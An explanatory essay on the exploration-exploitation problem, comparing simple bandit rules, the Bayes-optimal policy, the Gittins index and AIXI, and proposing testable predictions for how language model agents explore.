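# How language model agents explore, compared with Bayes-optimal agents

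## What is the exploration problem, and what is the best way to solve it?

The exploration problem, or exploration-exploitation tradeoff, is the choice between an action that has worked well so far and one that could teach the agent something useful for later. It comes up in any task where the agent learns an action's reward only by taking that action. A doctor faces it when choosing between two treatments for a series of patients, and so does a website choosing which of ten advertisements to show in a single slot. Statisticians have worked on it since at least 1933, when William Thompson proposed a rule for dividing patients between treatments in clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) recounts that academics largely ignored the rule for decades, and that internet companies then adopted it for advertising and recommendation.

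Language model agents face the same problem. A language model agent is a language model, such as GPT-4, that chooses actions in a loop. A program prompts the model with a description of the task and a record of past actions and results, carries out the action the model chooses, adds the result to the record and prompts the model again. The model's weights stay fixed, so the agent can learn about the task only from the text in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested this loop on a deliberately simple task. The agent has 100 rounds to press five buttons, one of which pays out with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4.

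### Bandits, regret and beliefs

The button task is a multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. There are $K$ options, or arms. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent picks one arm and sees a reward from that arm alone. In the Bernoulli bandit, every reward is 0 or 1, and arm $a$ gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability $\mu_a$ that the agent doesn't know. The agent's choices change only what it knows, not the arms themselves, which makes the bandit a clean test of exploration.

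The usual score is regret, the reward that the agent loses over all rounds against always choosing the best arm:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}),$$

where $\mu^*$ is the mean of the best arm and $a_t$ is the arm chosen in round $t$. An agent that presses the five buttons at random picks a worse one four times in five and loses 0.2 each time, so its expected regret over 100 rounds is 16.

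A Bayesian agent also needs beliefs about each arm's payout probability. For a Bernoulli arm, the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution, under which every payout probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The agent adds 1 to $\alpha$ after a success and 1 to $\beta$ after a failure, which gives exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. The numbers of successes and failures for each arm are therefore a sufficient statistic, and their order makes no difference to what the agent should believe or do.

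A small example with two arms separates most of the ideas in this field. The agent knows that the first arm gives an average reward of 0.55 per round. It knows only that the second gives a reward of 0 or 1, and it starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$, the probability that the reward is 1. The second arm therefore has an expected reward of 0.5 in the first round, but a 45% chance of being the better arm.

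### Four simple rules

A greedy agent estimates each arm's mean and chooses the arm with the highest estimate. In the example, it compares 0.5 with 0.55 and takes the known arm. This teaches it nothing, so it makes the same choice in every later round. An agent that knew the better arm from the start would earn 0.651 per round on average over the prior, so the greedy agent earns about 0.101 less on average every round.

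A greedy agent can still get stuck on a worse arm if it starts by pulling each arm once. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this agent as a baseline and note that, with constant probability, it never chooses the best arm again after those first pulls. Russo and colleagues explain why greedy agents get stuck. Suppose three arms succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, all with uniform priors, and the 0.7 arm happens to succeed on its first two tries. The greedy agent stays with it because its estimates for the others remain at 0.5. More pulls bring the estimate for the 0.7 arm down towards 0.7, but that is still above 0.5, so the agent keeps choosing it.

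Epsilon-greedy makes the greedy choice with probability $1-\epsilon$ and picks an arm uniformly at random with probability $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it tries the unknown arm in the example about one round in twenty at first, which is enough to escape the trap eventually. But the random choices ignore what the agent already knows. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has seen 600 successes in 1,000 tries of one arm, 400 in 1,000 of another, and 2 in 5 of a third. Only the third is worth exploring, but epsilon-greedy gives just as many exploratory pulls to the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first. With many arms, most of the exploration is wasted this way.

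UCB (upper confidence bound) directs exploration to where the uncertainty is. The agent plays each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_a$ the number of times the agent has played it and $t$ the round. The second term is the bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent plays the arm and grows slowly while the agent leaves it alone. This is a very patient rule. If the known arm in the example gets no bonus (there is nothing to be uncertain about), UCB keeps playing the unknown arm through about twenty failures in a row before it first switches to the sure 0.55. A few rounds later the bonus has grown enough to bring it back for another try.

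Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, is the 1933 rule. In each round the agent

1. draws one payout probability for each arm from its current posterior,
2. plays the arm with the highest draw,
3. updates that arm's Beta distribution with the result.

This way, the agent plays each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. For the three arms with 600, 400 and 2 successes, Russo and colleagues put those probabilities at about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so the agent explores the third arm, which could still be the best, and almost never plays the second. In the running example, the agent tries the unknown arm in the first round with probability 0.45.

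The 0.45 probability of exploring does not depend on how many rounds remain. If there is only one round, the agent can't use what it learns by exploring, but it still explores 45% of the time. Its expected reward is $0.45 \times 0.5 + 0.55 \times 0.55 = 0.528$, whereas always taking the known arm gives 0.55. Russo and colleagues make the same point with a gambler who plays a slot machine until his friends arrive. If he expects fewer plays than there are arms, he should settle for the best of the first few he tries, but under posterior sampling he would keep trying new ones.

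A deeper limitation is that posterior sampling only plays arms that might be the best, however much information another arm would provide. Russo and colleagues construct a bandit with $k$ ordinary arms, of which exactly one pays 1 and the rest pay 0, and an extra arm that never pays the maximum but whose payout reveals which ordinary arm is the good one. The sensible plan is to play the revealing arm once and collect 1 in every round after that. Posterior sampling never plays the revealing arm and instead tries the ordinary arms one at a time until it finds the good one, which for $k = 100$ takes about fifty rounds on average.

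### The Bayes-optimal policy

None of these rules weighs what a pull costs now against what the result will be worth later. The Bayes-optimal policy does exactly that: it is the rule of action with the highest expected total reward under the agent's prior, counting what each action will teach. Write $b$ for the agent's beliefs, $m_a(b)$ for the expected reward of arm $a$ under them, and $b^{a,1}$ and $b^{a,0}$ for the beliefs after arm $a$ has succeeded or failed. The value of having $n$ rounds left is then

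$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Big[\, m_a(b) + m_a(b)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,1}) + \big(1-m_a(b)\big)\,V_{n-1}(b^{a,0}) \Big], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

The first term in the bracket is the immediate reward. The other two are the value of continuing, averaged over what the agent might see. A pull that could change a later decision leads to beliefs with a higher value. The recursion already includes this value, so the formula has no exploration bonus and no randomness in the choice of arm.

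With one round left, the known arm is best, 0.55 against 0.5. With two rounds, trying the unknown arm first costs 0.05 in expectation. Half the time it succeeds, the agent's estimate rises to 2/3, and it stays with that arm for the second round. Half the time it fails, the estimate drops to 1/3, and the agent goes back to the known arm. The total is

$$0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.55 = 1.108,$$

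against 1.10 for taking the known arm twice. The value of information here is half of $(0.667 - 0.55)$, or 0.058, which just covers the price of 0.05. With three rounds a success pays off for longer and the comparison is no longer close: 1.725 for trying the unknown arm first and 1.65 for never trying it. Putting the trial off by one round gives 1.658, so if the agent is going to explore at all it should do it at once.

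Running the same calculation for the simple rules gives these expected totals over the prior:

| Rounds | Greedy (known arm throughout) | Posterior sampling | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.528 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.074 | 1.108 |
| 3 | 1.650 | 1.634 | 1.725 |
| 4 | 2.200 | 2.206 | 2.342 |

Until the fourth round, posterior sampling does worse than not exploring at all. It explores, but at the wrong times, and in tasks this short the timing matters more than the tendency to explore. The table also shows that a Bayes-optimal agent switches from exploiting to exploring when the horizon increases from one round to two and its beliefs stay the same. This suggests looking for the same switch in other agents. The four simple rules, as set out above, do not take the number of remaining rounds as an input.

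The reason people use simple rules anyway is the cost of the recursion, which has to assign a value to every set of beliefs the agent might come to hold. With two unknown Bernoulli arms and 100 rounds there are about 4.6 million possible combinations of success and failure counts, which a laptop can handle. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, lists it among the myths of the field that exact solutions are out of reach for all but tiny two-armed problems, and shows that much larger ones are feasible than researchers commonly believe. The number of arms is what does the damage. For five unknown arms and 100 rounds, the size of the button task, the same count comes to about 47 trillion. (Symmetry between the arms brings this down by a factor of at most 120.)

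### What the Gittins index solves

For one important family of bandits, there is a way around this growth. The first step is to find, for a single arm, how large a guaranteed reward per round would have to be before the agent preferred it to trying the arm. For the unknown arm in the example, this threshold is 0.5 with one round left, 0.556 with two and 0.591 with three. The sure arm gives 0.55, so it is the better choice with one round left, but the unknown arm is better with two.

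John Gittins used this break-even payment in the setting where the task never ends and the agent discounts the future, so that a reward $t$ rounds away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, with $\gamma$ below 1. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the formula for an arm about which the agent has beliefs $s$:

$$G(s) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big]}.$$

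Suppose the agent plays an arm for a while and stops at a time $\tau$ that may depend on the results. The arm's index is the highest ratio of discounted reward to discounted time that any stopping rule can achieve. Gittins proved in 1979 that always playing the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. Since each arm's index depends on that arm alone, the agent can solve $K$ small problems instead of one problem that grows exponentially with $K$.

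For an arm with a uniform prior, the index is about 0.559 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and about 0.70 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Both exceed the arm's expected reward of 0.5. The difference is the value of the chance to learn about the arm, and it grows as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

The theorem requires that the agent play one arm at a time, that the arms be independent, and that playing one arm leave the agent's beliefs about the others unchanged. The revealing arm breaks this last condition. The agent must also discount at a constant rate forever or, in the more general version in Scully and Terenin's *The Gittins Index* (2025), each arm must be a process that is certain to end in finite time. The button task meets neither condition because it is a bandit with a fixed number of undiscounted rounds. Even where the theorem holds, Scully and Terenin call the computation nontrivial for Bernoulli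 arms with Beta priors, because the counts can grow without limit, and they point to several practical approximations. They also quote the bandit theorist Tor Lattimore, who calls the setting that the theory covers the "miraculous case". Outside that setting, the index can still be a good heuristic, but it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

### Optimal in which sense?

People use "optimal exploration" to refer to at least three standards, and an agent can meet one but fail another, as the running example shows.

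A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average reward over all the environments that the prior allows, weighted by their probabilities. It therefore also has the lowest Bayesian regret (regret averaged over the prior), since the agent's choices don't affect the reward the best arm would have given. Which policy is optimal depends on the prior and the horizon. For example, an agent with a Beta(1,9) prior for the unknown arm, which has a mean of 0.1, would be right, given that prior, to leave that arm alone for many more rounds than the table covers. We therefore can't say how close an agent is to Bayes-optimal without specifying a prior. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fix the reward probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4 without drawing them from a distribution, and they compare the models with UCB, posterior sampling and greedy, which are reasonable baselines but not the Bayes-optimal policy.

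A guarantee of low worst-case regret holds in every environment, including those a given prior treats as unlikely. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that for any fixed set of payout probabilities, the regret of a good rule must grow at least in proportion to $\ln T$. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reviews results showing that posterior sampling achieves growth of that order. UCB does too. Logarithmic growth is slow, so the loss per round shrinks to almost nothing in a long task, but the guarantee is weak in a short one. UCB's twenty failures in a row matter little over 10,000 rounds but would take up the whole of a 20-round task. A Bayes-optimal agent with four rounds to play gives up on the unknown arm after one failure.

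A guarantee that an agent will eventually find the best arm does not limit how much reward it loses along the way. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed $\epsilon$ of 0.1 has this guarantee, because it keeps sampling every arm and its estimates converge on the true values. But it also keeps choosing at random in one round out of ten forever, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Asymptotic optimality is stricter. It requires the agent's expected reward to approach that of the best policy, so its rate of exploration has to fall to zero.

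A Bayes-optimal agent can fail to find the best arm. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the unknown arm has an index of about 0.70, so the agent tries it. If that try fails, the index drops to about 0.50, and the agent switches to the known arm, whose index is 0.55. Pulling the known arm gives no information about the unknown one, so the agent's beliefs never change again and it never switches back. If the unknown arm's true success probability is 0.9, this happens at least one time in ten, and the agent then loses an average of 0.35 per round from then on. When the agent switches, its posterior gives about a 20% chance that the unknown arm is better. Switching is still correct given its prior and discounting, because the expected loss from testing the unknown arm further is greater than the expected gain from the information. AIXI, the ideal agent whose prior covers all computable environments,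 can get permanently stuck through the same mechanism.

A language model agent that drops the best arm early and never returns to it has failed by a worst-case standard. By the Bayesian standard, it may have played correctly if its effective horizon was short or its prior made the arm look unpromising. A single run can't distinguish a mistake from correct play. But a Bayes-optimal agent with a broad prior and 100 undiscounted rounds should rarely abandon the best arm this way, so an agent that does so in a large share of many runs gives evidence that it isn't playing optimally for that prior and horizon.

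How much the standards differ in practice depends on the task. For bandits with two arms, Sudipto Guha and Kamesh Munagala proved that, for any horizon and averaged over the prior, posterior sampling chooses the worse arm at most twice as often as the policy that chooses it least often. This gives some support for using posterior sampling as a stand-in for the ideal. The revealing arm is a reason not to expect such a bound for bandits in general.

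Best-arm identification is a fourth goal that sometimes gets confused with these. The agent has a fixed number of trials and is judged only on the quality of its final choice, not on the rewards it collects during the trials. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a separate variant of the bandit problem. In the example, such an agent would spend all its trials on the unknown arm, because pulling the known arm gives it no information.

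### From bandits to environments with states

In most tasks people would give an agent, unlike in a bandit, an action changes what the agent can do next. The standard model for such tasks is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. When the agent doesn't know those probabilities, it has to explore, and a single informative action may be useless unless several others follow it.

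*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with the Chain problem, a row of five states. One action moves the agent to the right with probability 0.8 and sends it back to the start with probability 0.2. The other action has these probabilities reversed. The agent receives a reward of 2 each time it returns to the start, and a reward of 10 is available at the far end. Always choosing the first action is the best policy, but an agent that doesn't know the rules soon finds the 2 and may take a long time to find the 10. Getting from the start to the far end takes four moves to the right in a row. The agent manages this on 41% of attempts if it always chooses the first action, and on about 6% if it picks between the two actions at random. It therefore has to follow an exploration plan over several steps, which also makes posterior sampling harder to apply in environments with states than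 in bandits.

The Bayes-optimal policy carries over with little change. The trick is to treat the agent's knowledge as part of its situation. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the agent keeps counts $\phi_{s,a,s'}$ of how often it has ended up in each next state $s'$, starting from prior counts that play the role of the 1s in Beta(1,1). The pair $(s, \phi)$ of physical state and counts is itself the state of a larger decision process, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its probabilities are all known, because the agent can work out from its own counts how likely it is to see each outcome and what it would believe afterwards. If the agent knows the rewards $R(s,a)$, the recursion is

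$$V^*(s,\phi) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}\, V^*(s',\phi') \Big],$$

where $\phi'$ is $\phi$ with 1 added to the count for the move that took place. This is the bandit recursion with a physical state attached. The agent plans over changes in its own beliefs in the same way as it plans over movements in the world. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) puts the standing of the result carefully: the actions that solve the larger process are the best course for a Bayesian agent with respect to its prior.

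Finding the Bayes-optimal policy takes far more computation when actions change the state than it does in bandits. If every state can lead to every other, the number of situations the agent might reach grows as $|S|^t$ after $t$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With ten states and twenty steps, that is $10^{20}$. Storing old answers helps less than in ordinary planning because, as *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) points out, an agent that keeps learning may rarely or never hold the same beliefs twice. There is also no general counterpart of the Gittins index, since an action now changes the state that all the other actions start from.

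In practice, everyone approximates the full recursion. One early method, from Richard Dearden and colleagues in 1999, adds to each action's expected return an estimate of what perfect information about that action would be worth. This takes much less computation than the full recursion. But the method looks only one step ahead, so it undervalues actions that are useful only because they bring the agent to a place where it can learn something, such as the first three moves to the right in the Chain problem.

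## How would AIXI explore, and which of its predictions can be tested?

A Bayes-optimal agent can only learn what its prior allows. If the prior contains only Bernoulli bandits, the agent will never conclude that an arm gives a reward on every third pull, however long the pattern lasts. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior that contains every computable environment. AIXI can't be computed, but it precisely defines optimal exploration for an agent that assumes almost nothing about its task at the start.

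### The definition

In each round, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which is an observation together with a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of every possible next percept, given all the actions and percepts so far. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define AIXI for any scheme of discounting. For a task of $m$ rounds in which all rewards count equally, AIXI's choice in round $t$ is

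$$\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_1\dots e_m\mid a_1\dots a_m).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- $\nu(e_1\dots e_m\mid a_1\dots a_m)$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ would produce these percepts in response to these actions. The rounds before $t$ have already happened, so an environment that gave the actual past a low probability adds little to the sum. This is Bayes' rule without the normalising constant.
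- $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is the universal prior. $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about one in a million.
- $\mathcal M$ is the class of all computable environments. (The formal class is slightly larger, because it includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below.) The weighted sum over this class is the mixture environment, usually written $\xi$, and it gives AIXI's overall forecast.
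- The alternating maxima and sums are the planning. For each action it could take now, AIXI considers every percept that might follow, the best action after that percept, and so on until round $m$, and it adds up the rewards along the way.

Suppose a button has paid out 30 times in a row. One environment in the class is "the button always pays", and another is "the button pays until round 50 and then stops". If their descriptions take 10 and 20 bits, AIXI starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the simpler one. Both fit the 30 payments perfectly, so the odds don't change. AIXI expects the button to keep paying but never rules out a change, and this affects how it explores.

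Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's choices. A version that only has to come within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward is limit computable. Any test on a real agent must therefore use a special case, and a claim that a trained model approximates AIXI can only be about a restricted or approximate version.

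### AIXI in a Bernoulli bandit

The special case for this topic is the Bernoulli bandit. Replace $\mathcal M$ with the set of bandits whose arms have fixed payout probabilities, and replace the universal prior with a uniform prior on each arm. The sum over environments becomes an integral over payout probabilities. If arm $a$ has succeeded $s_a$ times and failed $f_a$ times, the mixture gives the observed rewards a probability of

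$$\prod_a\int_0^1\theta^{s_a}(1-\theta)^{f_a}\,d\theta\;=\;\prod_a\frac{s_a!\,f_a!}{(s_a+f_a+1)!}.$$

The probability that the next pull of arm $a$ succeeds is the value of this product with one more success, divided by its current value. This equals $(s_a+1)/(s_a+f_a+2)$, the mean of the arm's Beta posterior. Replacing $\xi$ with this forecast turns the alternating maxima and sums into the recursion for $V_n(b)$, where $n$ is the number of rounds left. So AIXI restricted to Bernoulli bandit environments is the Bayes-optimal bandit policy.

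Full AIXI would not play a bandit exactly this way. The Beta forecast is a computable environment, so AIXI's universal prior gives it some weight, but the prior also gives weight to environments in which arms alternate, drift or stop giving rewards. An agent that has read a correct description of the task can rule those out. The tests therefore use a Bayes-optimal agent that believes the prompt's description of the task.

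### Why it can stop exploring for good

With three rounds in the running example, the Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown arm before the known arm, which pays 0.55. If that pull fails, its estimate for the unknown arm drops to 1/3. Trying it again would earn 1/3 on average in the second round and at most 0.55 in the third, because even a success would only raise the estimate to 0.5. The total is 0.88, compared with 1.10 for taking the known arm twice. The agent therefore switches to the known arm and stays with it, as it did in the discounted version.

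Now suppose the unknown arm really gives a reward with probability 0.9. The first pull fails with probability 0.1, and the agent then drops the better arm for good, which lowers its expected reward by 0.35 in each of the remaining two rounds. The agent also switches to the known arm if the first pull succeeds and the second fails, because its estimate for the unknown arm is then 0.5 with one round to go. This happens with probability 0.09, so the agent finishes on the worse arm in 19% of runs, even though it plays optimally for its prior.

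The same calculation for longer tasks shows how this rate depends on the horizon.

| Rounds in the task | Expected gain over always taking the known arm | Consecutive failures at the start before it gives up | Runs that end on the known arm when the other pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | never tries the arm | 100% |
| 3 | 0.075 | 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.38 | 2 | 3% |

The shortest task in which the agent tries the unknown arm again after an initial failure has 20 rounds. Nearly all of the 3% comes from runs in which the first two pulls fail, or two of the first three do.

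Permanent mistakes are less likely in longer tasks. But if the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, the probability of a permanent mistake stays above zero even when the task never ends. The economist Michael Rothschild proved this in 1974 for a shop that chooses between two prices without knowing how likely a sale is at either. A shop that maximises its expected discounted profit eventually settles on one price, and there is a positive probability that it settles on the less profitable one. Economists call this incomplete learning. Two identical shops in identical markets can therefore settle on different prices, even though both follow the optimal policy.

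AIXI has a further reason to stop exploring, because its prior includes environments that change. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 before some unknown round $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each possible starting round $i$, and the agent discounts at $\gamma = 0.9$. At round 0, the second action has a 25% chance of already giving a reward of 1. Trying it once is worth 0.5875 per round on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore early.

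Suppose the agent also tries the second action at round 100 and gets nothing. The chance that it will never pay is now 102/103. Another try would be worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5, and waiting doesn't change the comparison. If the second action in fact starts paying at round 200, the agent will go on collecting 0.5 per round when it could have had 1.

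*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proves that AIXI has this problem in general. It isn't asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, whichever universal prior it uses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version of the proof that goes roughly as follows.

1. Take an environment where staying put pays 1/2 and exploring leads through a stretch of zero rewards so long that it covers almost all of the agent's discounted future.
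2. Suppose AIXI explored infinitely often in this environment. Each time, its true prospects would be close to zero, and closer every time. A Bayesian agent's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate in the long run, so AIXI's own estimate of its prospects would also have to approach zero.
3. But AIXI never rules out the true environment, whose posterior weight stays at or above its prior weight $w$. In that environment AIXI could collect 1/2 by staying put, so its estimate can't fall below $w/2$. This contradicts step 2, and AIXI must stop exploring after some round $t_0$.
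4. Now take a second environment that is identical until $t_0$, after which exploring pays 1. AIXI behaves the same way in it, never finds out, and gets 1/2 less than the best policy forever.

Orseau named this the "good enough effect".

Leike reports an important exception, a theorem of Hutter's that the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the best possible reward in Markov decision processes with finitely many states, if the agent can always get back to every state and its effective horizon keeps growing. Exploring such an environment takes a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps become a vanishing share of it, so the agent gives up only a tiny fraction of its reward by exploring. A fixed discount rate violates the horizon condition. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, the agent always looks only about ten steps ahead.

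### Dogmatic priors

In the examples so far, the priors are reasonable, and the agent stops exploring because it has seen discouraging results. Leike and Hutter's paper on bad priors shows that an unlucky choice of prior can keep AIXI from ever exploring.

The universal prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. This matters little for prediction, because changing the language changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. A predictor receives the same data whatever it believes, and those data correct its false beliefs. But an acting agent chooses which data it will see, so a false belief can prevent it from taking the action that would correct that belief.

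Leike and Hutter's construction starts from any computable policy, such as "always press button 1". They define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows this policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates, which they call hell. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows the policy, so its observations never change their relative weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent remains 91% sure that deviating leads to hell, and it expects at most about 0.09 from pressing any other button. It presses button 1 as long as it expects more than 0.1 per round from doing so. In a bandit, AIXI can therefore get stuck on any arm with a positive average reward.

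Leike and Hutter say that such priors should count as unnatural, but it is hard to find a criterion that excludes them. One idea is to accept only languages into which programs from a standard reference language can be translated with few extra bits. But the dogmatic language meets this criterion, since programs for the original language need only four extra bits in it when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Requiring short translations in both directions would limit the harm further, but the result would then depend on the choice of reference language.

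Another answer is to have someone else choose the exploratory actions. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter proposed a learning phase in which an operator overrides AIXI's controls and forces it to try many actions, so that it learns it isn't in hell. Leike's thesis supports part of this proposal. It describes a theorem that a Bayesian agent goes on to act optimally if it learns from the history of a sufficiently exploratory policy, even though it would not have explored enough itself. When to end the learning phase remains an open question, since the agent can't check how close it is to optimal without knowing the true environment.

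### Posterior sampling keeps exploring, at a price

Posterior sampling avoids the good enough effect. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues study an agent that draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. They prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment in the class.

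Leike explains why this works by dividing the environments the agent might draw into three groups. Some have an optimal policy that is also nearly optimal in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others are too optimistic. When the agent follows the optimal policy for one of these, it earns less than predicted and lowers that environment's probability. The rest are too pessimistic, and acting on them may not reveal the mistake. But the true environment always keeps some posterior probability, so the agent also keeps drawing good environments, and the rewards it then earns are evidence against the pessimistic ones.

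The theorem requires that the class be countable and contain the true environment, and that the agent commit to each draw for a full effective horizon. The convergence holds only on average, so the agent may go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rarer. There is no bound on how long convergence takes. To show that regret also grows more slowly than the number of rounds, Leike and colleagues need further conditions on discounting and, most importantly, an environment in which the agent can recover from its mistakes.

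Posterior sampling can still do far worse than the Bayes-optimal policy in a task of realistic length. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one safe arm always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe arm every time, so it never finds the best arm. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its regret over 100 rounds is only 1. Posterior sampling tries the other arms in search of the best one, and its regret is about 50.

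*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) reports a similar difference in simulations where agents had to find a single reward dispenser in a 10-by-10 maze. In 50 runs, the posterior sampling agent never found it before step 50, and it did far worse than an approximation of the Bayes-optimal agent. Aslanides attributes this to the agent's tendency to commit to policies that turn out to be irrelevant. Posterior sampling still did much better than an epsilon-greedy learner.

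Cohen and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the goal of asymptotic optimality. They prove that in an environment with traps, an agent that is certain to end up acting optimally will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal reward forever. An agent that gave up on some course of action after a finite number of tries would fail to become optimal in a computable environment where one more try leads to maximal reward forever, so it has to try everything infinitely often. If one course of action carries even a 1% risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is under 1%. The agent avoids destruction only if the dangerous option becomes unavailable, which is what Cohen and colleagues mean by incapacitated.

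Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never found out, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to. I find their argument persuasive for environments with traps, but it doesn't carry over to bandits, where no pull of an arm can do lasting damage. There, only the reward given up by exploring can justify stopping.

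### What a test can look for

The following predictions are inferences from the recursion for Bernoulli bandits and are not part of the theorems above. Each assumes that the agent believes its task description.

1. Exploration increases with the horizon and vanishes in the last round. With the same beliefs and more rounds to go, the agent should accept a higher price for information. In the running example, it starts to explore once the task has two rounds, and it forgives a first failure once the task has 20. Posterior sampling doesn't share this prediction in bandits, because it takes no account of the horizon there.

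2. Uncertainty has value only where it could change a later choice. Suppose the unknown arm pays either 0 or 0.5. It can't beat 0.55 on average, so the agent should never try it, although a rule with a fixed bonus for uncertainty might. Or suppose the unknown arm is on offer in this round only. Whatever the agent learned from it would be useless, so it should take the known arm even with many rounds to go. Posterior sampling gets the first case right and the second wrong, since it would still try an ordinary unknown arm 45% of the time. It also never plays an arm that can't be the best but reveals which one is.

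3. The order of past outcomes makes no difference. One success followed by two failures should lead to the same choice as two failures followed by one success, if the arm and the number of remaining rounds are the same. This holds only for an agent that believes the payout probabilities are fixed. One that suspects drift has good reason to give recent results more weight. Posterior sampling shares this prediction, but for the probabilities of its choices, so a test needs repeated runs from the same history.

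4. An exact summary changes nothing. If a prompt replaces a log of 60 pulls with the number of successes and failures for each arm, the ideal agent's choice stays the same, because the counts are a sufficient statistic. The same goes for posterior sampling's choice probabilities. A real agent that plays differently with the summary either reads something into the order of the log or fails to extract the counts from it.

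5. Randomness is never needed. The value of a random choice is an average of the values of the options, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. With three rounds left in the example, trying the unknown arm first is worth 1.725 and starting with the known arm is worth at most 1.658. Tossing a coin between them gives about 1.69. The agent may choose at random between equally good options, but not otherwise. Posterior sampling is the opposite case, because all of its exploration comes from random draws.

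6. Lock-in happens at a rate that one can calculate, and the rate is above zero. For an arm that pays 0.9 in the example, it is 19% in a three-round task and 3% in a 20-round task. An agent can therefore deviate from the ideal by abandoning the best arm too rarely as well as too often. The measurable form of lock-in is the suffix failure, a run in which the best arm never appears after a given round. Posterior sampling always has some chance of returning. After one failure of the unknown arm, it goes back with a probability of about 20% in each round, though by chance it will stay away for the next ten rounds about 10% of the time.

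Predictions 3 and 4 don't distinguish the Bayes-optimal policy from posterior sampling. It is better to test how an agent responds to the horizon and what it does in the last round, because the two policies differ in both, even in a task with two arms and very few rounds.

### How much the free prior leaves to test

The main obstacle to all such tests is that the ideal doesn't specify which prior to use. Leike and Hutter prove that in a task of finite length, for every deterministic policy there is a universal prior under which only that policy is optimal. They also construct a prior under which all policies are equally good. If an experimenter doesn't restrict the prior, no behaviour can show that an agent isn't Bayes-optimal.

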